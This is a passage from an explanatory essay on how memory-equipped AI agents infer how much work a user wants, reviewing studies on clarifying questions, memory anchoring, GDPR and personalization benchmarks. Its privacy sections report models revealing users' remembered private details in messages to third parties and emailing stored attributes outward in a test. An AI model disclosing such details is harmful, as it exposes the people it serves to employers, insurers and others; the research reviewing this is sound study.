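- "Is half a page enough?" If she says yes, the agent delivers it. If she says no, level 2 is the best choice, and it falls short only if she wanted level 3. The expected cost is 0.10 × 4 = 0.4, so the question is worth 1.1.
- "Do you want a full market study?" If she says no, which is likely, the agent still can't tell level 1 from level 2. It delivers level 2, at an expected cost of 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, so the question is worth only 0.4.

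A question is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. This fits the October 2025 Model Spec, which tells the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025).

The calculation assumes that she replies in time. If she is on a plane until just before the meeting, an agent that waits for her answer may deliver nothing. It can start on the half-page version while it waits, since she will need those prices whichever version she wants. She may also not know what she wants until she sees a draft. *Programming by Chat* found that developers often specify their tasks gradually, and a manager who has never seen an exhaustive study may not know whether she wants one.

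Time spent answering questions also adds up. A two-minute question is well worth asking once, but less so before every routine comparison, particularly if the agent forgets the answers. In Liang and colleagues' tests of learning from feedback, questions helped mainly while the agent was still learning. This suggests that an agent should ask early in a working relationship and again when its evidence is old. In the manager's case, the question was worth at most 0.92 in April, just after she cut the comparison, and is worth up to 1.5 in October.

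Coding agents probably ask too few questions. The developers in *SWE-chat* objected or interrupted far more often than Claude Code asked them a question. But many of those objections were about faulty work, which a question about scope would not have prevented. None of this evidence directly measures the value of asking about a target level.

### Starting short and offering more

The agent can also send half a page with an offer such as "I can extend this to a full comparison in ten minutes". If the manager can get more that easily, the loss for each missing level might fall from 4 to 1. The expected loss is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.55, far less than the 1.5 for sending level 2 straight away. Asking first is better only if the question takes less than about five and a half minutes of her time, which is equivalent to a loss of 0.55.

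This works best when the longer version builds on the shorter one. The agent can check more suppliers and add them to the same page. But if a precise cost model needs a different structure from the rough one, the agent has to start again, and the offer saves her much less.

The offer also doesn't help if she first opens the page in the meeting, because each missing level then adds 4 to the loss again and the expected loss returns to 2.2. A moderate risk of this is tolerable. With a 50% chance that she opens it in time, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 2.2 ≈ 1.4, still slightly below 1.5. But if the agent knows that she reads everything on the way into the room, it should send level 2.

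A third option is to put the half page at the top and attach the checked comparison below it. According to Zvi, OpenAI wants the model to cover the different readings of an ambiguous question where possible, and this is one way to do it. If the manager loses only 0.5 by having to skip the attachment, the expected loss is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 4 ≈ 0.7. That is slightly more than for the short page with an offer, but she has the comparison if she needs it in the meeting. Attaching the extra work doesn't help when the harm from doing too much comes from side effects, because the agent has already caused them by the time she decides not to read on.

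### Stating the assumed level

When history influences its choice, the agent can say so in the covering message with a short line such as "I kept this short, as with your last two comparisons." Otherwise, the manager might assume that the three suppliers on the page came from a full search. Once she knows that the agent chose to stop there and why, she can correct the choice in a few words. She might reply "Not this time," which changes only this comparison, or "I need more detail these days," which also means the agent should update its notes.

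Suppose her loss from a gap is 1 unit per level if she notices it in time to fix it, and 4 units if she doesn't. If the line raises her chance of noticing from 50% to 90%, the expected loss from half a page falls from about 1.4 to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 0.7.

The line also makes it easier for her to object, so her silence is better evidence that half a page was enough. This only works if she reads the line, and she may stop reading it if the agent attaches the same sentence to everything.

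OpenAI's guidance offers support both for disclosing the use of remembered information and for using it without comment. In one of the Spec's examples, which Infobae describes, the model helps someone compare job offers. It may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. But in Zvi's summary, the model should use remembered information "silently or naturally" where it can.

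These are consistent if the assistant discloses only the assumptions the user might want to change. In Clubic's example of a marketing plan for a restaurant group, ChatGPT should reuse the names of the group's three restaurants without asking. It doesn't need to announce that it remembered them. A target level is more like the job priorities, because a wrong guess changes the result in a way the reader may not notice. Clubic also quotes OpenAI's standard that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. The manager can't judge that if she doesn't know her history made the comparison shorter.

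### Asking for a fresh start

Suppose she replies, "Forget how we usually do this and start from scratch." By the order of authority, the agent should now set her history aside. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have trouble doing this. They keep relying heavily on what they remember even when the user asks them not to, a problem the paper calls *memory anchoring*.

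Researchers simulated long research and tutoring projects, with plans, drafts and reports that changed over time. They gave a model a request, such as to revise a draft or criticise a plan, along with a summary of the user's profile and the relevant history. A second model scored how much the response depended on that memory, from 1 (mostly general knowledge) to 5 (closely follows the project's documents and decisions). Human annotators compared pairs of responses and largely agreed with the scores, especially when the two scores were far apart.

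Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small Qwen models with instructions to rely on memory a little, moderately or heavily. Most responses scored 4 or 5 whatever the instruction. These models are more than a year old, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones do better.

The researchers then trained the two Qwen models to follow the user's preferred level of reliance, and called the result SteeM. Good examples were hard to collect because the models rarely produced low-reliance responses on request. The researchers therefore scored whatever responses the models gave, then had another model rewrite each request to specify the level of reliance its response showed. They trained the models on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for matching the requested level and for the quality of their answers.

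The table shows the average gap between the requested and actual scores, so lower is better.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Untrained, with a detailed description of the desired level | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| SteeM, trained on examples only | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| SteeM, full training | 1.19 | 1.13 |

GPT-5 averaged 1.40 on the same test and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.44. The improvement is consistent but smaller than it looks. If the five levels were equally common in the test, a model whose responses always scored 3 would have an average gap of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1.2 without adapting to the user at all. The training also rewarded the models for reducing this gap.

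A small human study gives better evidence that SteeM follows the requested level of reliance on memory. Annotators saw two responses to the same basic query, written for different levels, and chose the one that relied more on memory. With Qwen3-8B, their choice matched the intended order 77% of the time for SteeM and 65% for the model with a detailed description; guessing would give 50%. Response quality, as scored by a separate model, stayed about the same.

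For the larger model, leaving out some memories worked almost as well as SteeM. Huang and colleagues had another model select which memories to keep for each request, and a judge compared the results with SteeM's. SteeM won 58.6% of comparisons when the smaller model was used but only 51.7% with the larger one, where it lost on one of the four kinds of task. Huang and colleagues point out that leaving memories out can also remove important facts and constraints.

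The study measures how much a response draws on past content, not how much work the user wants. When the manager asks for a fresh start, she may be tired of seeing the same five suppliers but still want half a page, or she may be happy with the suppliers and want far more detail. A single scale from 1 to 5 can't distinguish these cases, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have more nuanced wishes.

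The agent should therefore find out which part of her history she wants it to ignore. If it is only the notes on length, the software can start a new session without them and keep the note about checking every price. This is probably more reliable than keeping all the notes and telling the model to disregard some.

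## Privacy limits on inferring and keeping target levels

Leaving some notes out of a session keeps them from influencing one comparison, but the notes still exist and other people may be able to read them. A reader can infer a good deal from a record of how much work someone wants, especially if it covers many months, even though it looks harmless compared with a medical file.

| What the record shows | What a reader might infer | Another explanation |
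| --- | --- | --- |
| "Quick version" on every request since May | Her workload is too much for her | Her staff now handle the details |
| "Explain the basic terms each time" | She doesn't know her field | The explanations are for her readers |
| "Free sources only" | She or her department is short of money | Paid data added nothing last time |
| Half a page on Tuesdays, full reports on other days | She has regular medical treatment | The board meets on Tuesdays |
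| An exhaustive study of one competitor as an employer | She plans to leave | Her company is losing staff to it |

A reader who guesses correctly from the record learns something the principal may have told nobody, and the principal may have to answer for something that isn't true if the guess is wrong.

People often don't choose to create these records. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without the user asking, and 35% of the users had health-related information in memory.

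### "Accepts minimal work"

Suppose the purchasing manager's employer provides her agent and can read its memory. Before her annual review, her director finds the note "accepts minimal work" and concludes that she has low standards.

The agent wrote that note after twenty supplier comparisons, most of them for meetings where half a page was enough. The note describes what she accepts from software, which may be very different from the work she hands in. She may have checked the contract terms herself each time. The agent chose the word "minimal" and didn't record the kind of task.

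Even without these problems, the note would be weak evidence about her. Suppose 10% of managers are careless, and that agents write such a note about 80% of the careless ones and 50% of the careful ones, since short comparisons are common. Among 1,000 managers, 80 careless and 450 careful ones then have the note. The probability that a manager with the note is careless is 80/530, or about 15%, which is hardly more than the 10% the director started with. (The figures are illustrative.)

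A note reading "half a page for comparisons before meetings" would be harder to misunderstand. But the director could still use it against her, and managers who know this may start asking for sixty pages they don't want. The agent would then learn what looks good in a review, and the history would no longer help it do their work.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from her article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), offers a reason why the director shouldn't read the information even though the manager shared it. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* summarises the theory, those norms depend on the type of information, its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, and the terms on which it moves (the "transmission principle").

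When the manager writes "half a page, I'm presenting in ten minutes", she tells her agent how much she wants so that it can do the task. If a deputy reads the note while covering for her, the recipient changes but the purpose stays the same, so she would probably not object. When the director reads it for her review, both the recipient and the purpose change.

The theory is less helpful where people disagree about the norms. The director may say that everyone expects a company to inspect its own tools, and agents with memory are too new to have settled customs. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* also cites a survey by Tran and others of 300 ChatGPT users. When judging whether a flow of information was appropriate, the users gave more weight to safeguards such as anonymisation than to the recipient's trustworthiness.

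A memory may be relevant and still be something the assistant shouldn't mention. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) tests this with sensitive facts that bear on a request when nothing in the request invites the assistant to mention them. The same issue arises when the manager's agent explains why a comparison is short. It can write "As with your last two comparisons" in a covering message, but "Because you have treatment on Tuesdays" would be inappropriate, particularly if she forwards the message.

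### Remembered facts in messages to other people

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect such norms. Models wrote messages on behalf of ten fictional people, for example to a landlord or a bank. Each person had an average of 147 remembered facts, and the model saw all of them every time. GPT-5 had labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns. *CIMemories* scored only the facts on which all three viewpoints agreed, so a disputed case like the director's would probably be excluded.

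In the table, the violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across five attempts at each task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
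| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These models are all more than a year old, and the violation rate is higher than the risk from a single message. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. But an agent sends many messages, and if each has a 0.5% chance of revealing that the manager "accepts minimal work", the chance that at least one of 200 does is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%.

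In one task, GPT-5 had to explain a change in productivity to a performance review committee. It revealed none of the health or financial facts it should have withheld, but it revealed 20.4% of the inappropriate details about the person's schedule, along with 81.7% of the schedule details the committee needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure, because the model picks the right subject but fails to filter out inappropriate details within it. A note about how much work the manager accepts would be closely related to the subject of such a message, so it may be among the harder details to withhold.

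When told to be more careful about privacy, GPT-5 revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also left out more necessary ones. Training may work better. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had a violation rate of about 26% after 48 of these tasks, but training kept the rate below 5%. However, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness may lead it to volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

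*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that much of the published *CIMemories* dataset lacks labels, and that many of its memories make sense only alongside others. None of these studies includes a target level among the remembered facts. *BenchPreS* comes closer, because its models misapplied stored preferences in messages to third parties.

### What ordinary text gives away

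An agent can disclose something that no single note contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session links the code to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, these records show that the user is attending counselling there on that date.

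In each of 288 such test cases, the agent received an ordinary task that didn't require the secret and a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. The agent stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 22.9% of cases when it could see the complete history. The main experiment used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones. In a separate test, removing the clues that connected the sessions could change whether the agent stated the secret, even though every individual detail remained.

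A target level could help reveal sensitive information when combined with other notes. A target of "half a page on Tuesdays" reveals little by itself, but if another note mentions a clinic that runs a programme on Tuesdays, the two together could suggest that the principal attends it. An agent that checks each note separately for sensitive content when writing it would pass both.

People who receive the agent's work can also draw conclusions from it. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 research by Staab and others showing that language models can infer personal attributes from text. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) inferred what was in an assistant's memory from routine messages it wrote that didn't mention the remembered information. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 kinds of remembered information, such as a health condition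 or a financial event, from the output of Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier detected 63.8% of the cases where the information was in memory and raised a false alarm in 31.9% of the cases where it wasn't.

If one user in ten has a given health condition, a positive result from this classifier is correct only about 18% of the time (0.064 out of 0.351). That is poor evidence about one person, but it could matter to an insurer screening thousands of people.

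A colleague who gets half a page from the manager's agent and three pages from everyone else's can see the difference without a classifier. The manager can't keep her target level secret from the people who receive the work, so the realistic aim is to protect the reasons behind it.

Telling the agent to keep those reasons secret can make them easier to infer. In tests with secret numbers, Fairoze and colleagues recovered about 5% of the digits from Claude Opus 4.6 when the confidentiality instruction was one short line and 64% when it was a long policy, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The more strictly a model had to protect a number, the more it avoided that number's digits elsewhere, which revealed the number. Not loading a sensitive note is therefore safer than loading it with an instruction to keep it secret.

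### What the GDPR covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines profiling in Article 4(4) as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The article's examples include performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences and reliability. An agent that estimates the manager's target level from her past reactions is evaluating a preference, so it is very probably profiling her even if nobody else sees the result.

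The GDPR allows this but requires a legal basis, a specified purpose, and no more data than the purpose needs. If the company kept the notes so the agent could do her work, using them in her review is a different purpose, which the company would have to justify separately.

She also has several rights over the notes:

- **Access (Article 15):** She can ask for a copy of the data about her and an explanation of what it is for.
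- **Erasure (Article 17):** She can have data deleted on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs it for the original purpose.
- **Objection (Article 21):** If the company relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, she can object to the profiling for reasons to do with her own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

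At work, she would normally send these requests to her employer, which decides why and how the agent uses her data. For a personal account, she would send them to the assistant's provider.

These rights very likely extend to what the agent inferred. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and in *Nowak* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. An agent's note about what its principal accepts is similar. Such a note is harder to correct than a wrong date, because "accepts minimal work" is partly an opinion. The principal may do better to ask for the missing context to be added or for the note to be deleted.

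The UK's data protection regulator has warned in draft guidance, quoted in *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), that erasing someone's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting an AI model. This difficulty applies to a target level that a company has trained into a model, but not to one stored in a text note. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to state that existing access and deletion rights apply to long-term memory, and that "deleted" means the information can no longer affect answers or actions.

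### The digital omnibus

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus, but the amendments aren't law yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own, and Barczentewicz expects the negotiations to run into 2027 (*Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*).

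Three of the proposals could affect records of target levels.

The most important change concerns the legal basis. According to a report by the privacy group noyb, summarised in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the Council's text would presume that companies that use or train AI have a legitimate interest in processing personal data. An employer could then keep notes on target levels without asking for consent. The manager would still have the right to object, which would matter more than it does now.

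The Council would also let organisations refuse access requests made with "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's example is a series of nearly identical requests meant only to cause harm, so a single request from a manager who wants to see the notes behind a bad review should be safe. The Commission's original version would give her more reason to worry because, according to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*, it might let an organisation refuse requests made to gain leverage.

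The two accounts differ on pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council keeps the definition of personal data and only clarifies when pseudonymised data fall under it. The Paypers reports that noyb thinks the change would in practice take many user IDs outside the GDPR. For the manager, this makes little difference as long as the notes stay with her employer, which can look up whose code it is. It could matter if the employer passed the notes to an independent company that can't look up the code.

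Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that workers will find it harder to prove a violation if companies have to document less. The manager might suspect that the note influenced her review but have no record of who opened it.

### Viewing, editing and deleting

A formal request can take weeks, so most people will rely on the assistant's own settings. The major assistants let users delete at least some of their stored data, and several also let users view it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer temporary or incognito chats, which keep a conversation out of later memory.

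Jarin and colleagues tested how well viewing and deleting stored memories works. In June and July 2026 they told five assistants about two fictional people, covering 83 personal attributes such as age, diet and medical history. They then checked the memory page, asked each assistant what it remembered in general, and asked about each attribute separately. After that, they deleted everything and asked again. The first three columns of figures give the share of attributes that were revealed, and the last two give the share of answers that revealed the attribute asked about.

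| Assistant | Shown on memory page | General question | Specific questions | Revealing answers before deletion | Revealing answers after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

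Specific questions uncovered 21 percentage points more than the memory page on average, although Claude showed no gap. The manager should therefore check the list of memories and also ask "how long do I like my supplier comparisons to be?" She can also narrow a note that is too broad, if the product allows it, but the agent may still apply the edited note to the wrong tasks.

The figures after deletion are less reliable. Copilot's rate barely moved in the first set of accounts but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% in a second set. The researchers chose unusual details to rule out lucky guesses, but such guesses are hard to rule out for something like relationship status. The study used only two fictional people, so it can show that deletion sometimes fails, but not how often it fails for users in general.

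The researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memories. Deleting only a chat may leave the inference in place. When OpenAI introduced saved memories in 2024, it told users that deleting a chat didn't erase the memories ChatGPT had saved from it. If the manager deleted only her April conversation, "prefers short answers" would remain without the evidence that she was about to go into a meeting, so her attempt to protect herself would make the record less accurate.

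Pasted text can create memories the user never intended. When the second set of accounts received text containing cues such as "remember", the share of attributes Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. So if the manager pastes in a colleague's email that ends "remember, one page is plenty", her agent might save the colleague's preference as hers.

Stored information can also leave the product. In a proof of concept, Gemini sent emails that disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient at least once. The researchers designed the test to draw out this information, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary emails disclose it.

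### Evidence against data minimisation

The shortest note can do the most damage, even though data minimisation, the GDPR's principle of keeping no more than the purpose needs, seems to favour it. "Accepts minimal work" contains no details of meetings. The longer note on the April comparison would have protected the manager from her director's conclusion, because it includes the occasion and makes clear that it rests on one edit. However, it also reveals when she met finance and what she removed beforehand.

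Memory systems that track changes well tend to keep even more. Besides recording what changed and why, *TRANSMEM* stores every message to keep the history complete. The reason for a change is useful to the agent, but it may also be the most sensitive part. A note that the manager wants less detail "since starting treatment" is much more intrusive than the same note without the reason. Du writes that designers who want the most useful memory are tempted to store everything, which makes privacy and deletion harder to manage.

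The agent could store how strongly the evidence supports each level without storing the evidence itself. For the April cut, the likelihoods under the three levels were in the ratio 12 : 2 : 1. An entry such as "meeting comparisons, April 2026, 12 : 2 : 1" leaves out finance, the suppliers and her edits. If she asks the agent to forget the cut, it can divide the ratio out of its estimate, and the probability of level 1 falls from 0.77 back to 0.35.

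The drawback is that the agent can't reconsider what the cut meant. If she explains in June that half of the suppliers she deleted had wrong prices, an agent with the full note can redo the calculation and lower the probability of level 1 to 0.43. With the ratio alone, it can only keep the entry or delete it. (Current agents write notes in words, so in practice the entry might read "one strong sign of level 1".)

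**Expiry dates.** Du points out that deleting records at a fixed age is predictable but ignores context. It is better to delete a note when it stops affecting what the agent does. With the ageing and costs assumed earlier, that happens in the third month, when the agent goes back to level 2 for a plain request, as it would with no history. Keeping the April note beyond July brings little benefit, although it could still change the agent's choice when new evidence arrives. Her instruction to check every price should last much longer, and it is less revealing.

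Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping highly sensitive memories on the user's own device and releasing only a less revealing version for each task. The provider then holds less data, but this won't protect the manager from her director if the company owns the device.

An agent could keep separate memories for work and private life, or for each audience, as *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes. This fits contextual integrity well and breaks some of the connections that Yang and colleagues found revealing. But a note can lose its meaning when it is separated from the notes that explain it. Separating memories by kind of task would also make predictions less accurate. In the earlier example, twenty jobs of four different kinds lowered the prediction for the manager's first contract review from 7 to 5.5, and an agent that couldn't see those jobs would still predict 7.

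For the manager, the agent could reasonably keep one memory for all her work, separate from anything about her private life, with a coarse level for each kind of task. The details behind each level could go in a separate file that only she can open. The system would keep them for about three months, while her reactions are recent enough for her to correct the agent's reading of them, and then delete them. Her employer would also need a rule against using the notes in reviews, because a reader looking for faults can hold even "half a page for meeting comparisons" against someone.

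## Testing whether history improves the estimate

Keeping notes about the manager reduces her privacy, so the notes ought to make the agent's work fit her better. Several studies have measured how much it helps to know a person's history. They mostly found modest gains, and in one study notes about the right person helped no more than notes about someone else.

### Skills built from developers' sessions

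*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) tested whether skills built from each developer's past sessions improved later work for the same developer. Skills are short instruction files that an agent reads before it starts work.

The experiment used the 206 sessions in *SWE-chat*, from 13 developers, whose code could be restored to its original state. A fifth of each developer's sessions formed the test set. A model wrote the skill from the other sessions, with instructions to keep a rule only if messages from at least two sessions supported it. A coding agent then redid the 42 test tasks. A simulated developer, who knew the requirements from the original session, asked for whatever was still missing, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the result out of 100. Five random splits of the data gave 210 replays for each row of this table.

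| What the agent read first | Average score | Replays with a follow-up request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 65.27 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own skill | 67.64 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's skill | 67.75 | 27.6% |
| One skill pooled from all the developers | 68.38 | 30.0% |

The developer's own skill added 2.37 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.084). Only the pooled skill was significantly better than no skill (*p* = 0.003), and it scored almost the same (68.37) when the researchers left out the developer's own sessions. So the benefit seems to come mainly from general advice about good work. If the researchers had compared only the first two rows, they might have attributed the benefit to knowing the person.

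Huang and colleagues also tried eight combinations of models for writing and using the skills. The developer's own skill raised the score in six, but only one increase was statistically significant. If skills made no difference, at least one of eight independent comparisons would still look significant about a third of the time.

Two computer science students checked 91 claims from ten of the skills against the developers' sessions. Each found at least weak support for about 87% of the claims, which suggests the skills weren't simply inaccurate.

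The results were better when the history contained similar work. In one of the five splits, 12 test tasks had six or more related sessions in the developer's history. On these, the developer's own skill scored 10.17 points higher than no skill and 8.92 points higher than another developer's skill. On the other 30 tasks, its average effect was close to zero. Twelve tasks are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which twenty supplier comparisons predicted the next comparison well and a contract review poorly.

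The finding most relevant to target levels is that every kind of skill made the agent do more. With no skill, it changed an average of 1.65 files and reported successful checks in 43.1% of runs. The developer's own skill raised these figures to 2.22 files and 58.9%, and another developer's raised them to 1.79 files and 54.1%. An agent that does more after reading someone's history may therefore be doing so simply because it was given instructions.

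The experiment also gave a preference for less work little chance to show. The model that refined the skills had instructions never to write a rule that could justify doing less than the developer requested. The simulated developer could ask for missing work but had no way to object to extra work. (The scoring instructions did mention minimal changes, but only as part of one criterion out of six.)

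### Notes carried from session to session

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit when each user's preferences applied to every task. They simulated 100 users who worked through 20 problems from each of five sets, including mathematics, logic and medicine. Each user had three fixed preferences, such as answers of at most three sentences, or several approaches with their trade-offs. If an answer violated a preference, the user restated the preference and used nothing from the answer. After each session, the agent with memory updated its notes about the user.

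| Model | Problems solved, no memory | Problems solved, with notes | Corrections per session, no memory | Corrections per session, with notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | 2.98 | 1.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 2.67 | 2.62 |

These are older models, and how much memory helped them depended on the notes. Qwen had the weakest result, solving slightly fewer problems with memory than without it. After the researchers trained it to write more complete notes, it solved 39.6% and needed 2.01 corrections on average. With Llama-3.3-70B, the memory system Mem0 added only 1.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the researchers' own notes. The researchers attribute the difference to Mem0 storing facts about the problems instead of how the user likes to work.

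The design explains part of the gain in problems solved, because users ignored even correct information if it came in the wrong form. The drop in corrections, which was fastest over the first five sessions, is better evidence that the agents learned the preferences.

A three-sentence limit is close to a target level, but the test can only detect answers that are too long. A user has reason to object to a fourth sentence, but not to a single sentence when three would have been more useful. The test also doesn't penalize an agent for overgeneralizing, since every preference applies to every problem.

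Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, who took on assigned preferences similar to those of the simulated users. By the third coding session, the median conversation was 6 turns long when the assistant had memory and 10 when it didn't. Participants said personalization was less effective when the sessions mixed writing, mathematics and coding.

### VitaBench 2.0 and a user whose tastes change

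*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) makes preferences harder to find and lets them change. It has 56 simulated users and 819 tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel. The preferences appear only in past conversations and activity logs, about a fifth of which are misleading or irrelevant. Each user's preferences change 48 times on average. The agents worked from the full history, a summary they rewrote as new records arrived, or up to eight passages retrieved for their similarity to the request.

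Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with average success of 50.3% using the full history, 45.4% using its summary and 43.0% using retrieval. Of the 27 model configurations tested, 14 did slightly better with the summary than with the full history, but the six strongest all did worse.

None of these conditions removes the history altogether, so the comparison can't show how much history helps. The *HabitusMem* tests on the same benchmark included a baseline without memory, and average reward was nearly four times as high with the full history. History matters on this benchmark because the tasks depend on preferences not stated in the request.

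Chen and colleagues also gave the agents the users' true preferences, so that they had nothing to infer. The Claude models then averaged 51.2%, compared with 46.0% using the full history, and the DeepSeek models averaged 52.7%, compared with 44.1%. Even with perfect inference, the agents would therefore have failed almost half the tasks, and better notes about how much the users wanted would not have prevented those failures.

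One of the users switches from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes, discovers durian a few months later, and eventually stops eating pork. Throughout, she wants deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3, a minimum like the house seller's $15,000. When she asks for a Cantonese sweet soup, two shops offer the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 and the other 4.0. With the full history or a summary, the agent chose the shop rated 5.0. With retrieval, it chose the shop rated 4.0 without looking up the rating, because the retrieved passages mentioned durian but not the minimum rating.

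On a later order for scissors, retrieval missed the minimum rating again, but the agent passed because it happened to choose a shop rated 4.7. To find out whether the agent uses a standard, a tester has to change the history and see whether the result changes.

### Missed goals and invented goals

An agent that infers unstated wishes can also go wrong by adding wishes the person doesn't have. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) measured both errors with planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. A simulated person had several goals but told the robot only some of them. A language model saw the stated goals and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and had to list all the goals. In a second experiment, it could first question another model that played the person and knew the goals.

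The table shows two of the ten combinations of model and puzzle type tested with Gemma and Qwen. An answer counts as fully correct only if it includes every goal and adds no others.

| Model and puzzle | Condition | Unstated goals found | Answers with an invented goal | Fully correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | No questions | 33% | 19% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | After asking | 66% | 38% | 42% |
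| Qwen3.5-27B, planetary rovers | No questions | 75% | 5% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, planetary rovers | After asking | 70% | 34% | 37% |

Looking only at the goals found, Qwen seems almost unaffected by asking. But it invented goals far more often afterwards, so it got fewer answers right. Gemma also invented more, but it found so many more of the real goals that asking was still worthwhile. (The model that played the person sometimes gave false information, so these results may understate the value of asking a real person.)

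The puzzles have no interaction history, and their goals are things to achieve, not amounts of work. But a test of inferred ambition also needs to count both errors, which here are delivering too little and delivering too much. With the default probabilities from the packaging example, an exhaustive study is too much for 80% of requests, yet an agent that always delivers one would get a perfect score on a test that counts only missing work. If the test counted only unwanted work, an agent could get a perfect score by always sending half a page.

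### A test for target levels

A direct test would start with people who have used an agent for some time and whose reactions show that they prefer either short or thorough supplier comparisons. Each person makes a new request. The tester then runs the agent on that request in several ways:

- **Own history:** the agent sees the person's real record.
- **Opposite history:** the agent sees the same past requests and outputs with the reactions reversed, so that where she deleted half, she now asks for more.
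- **No history:** the agent has only the request, which shows what it does by default.
- **Irrelevant history:** the agent sees a record of the same length that reveals nothing about the level, such as a year of meeting-room bookings. This shows whether extra text alone changes its behaviour, as another developer's skill did.
- **Stated level:** the request says how much the person wants. If the agent still misses, inference isn't the problem.

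Each person receives one of these versions, chosen at random, without knowing which. Showing her several would distort the ratings, because a two-page comparison looks thin beside a sixty-page one. She uses her version for its real purpose and then rates it as too little, right or too much. She should rate length, coverage and checking separately, since she may want one page with every price checked. She needs a list of what the agent searched and checked so that she can judge the coverage. A separate question should cover mistakes, so that a wrong price doesn't count as too little work.

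Some test requests should fall outside the history, such as a first contract review for someone who has only asked for comparisons. Others should follow a change, such as when the comparisons start going to auditors. *STALE* tests such changes for facts about a person, and the same approach would work for levels of ambition. The histories must also contain only sessions from before the test request. Huang and colleagues split their sessions at random, so a skill could draw on sessions from after the test task, and the study couldn't test for change.

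Sometimes an agent should ask a question before acting on a request. In one *VitaBench 2.0* task, a user who wants strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon orders a coffee for a meeting without giving the time. The Claude models averaged only 27.4% on tasks like this, where the agent has to ask or look something up. A test of target levels should let the agent ask questions, and the tester should record how much of the person's time they take.

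### Reading the results

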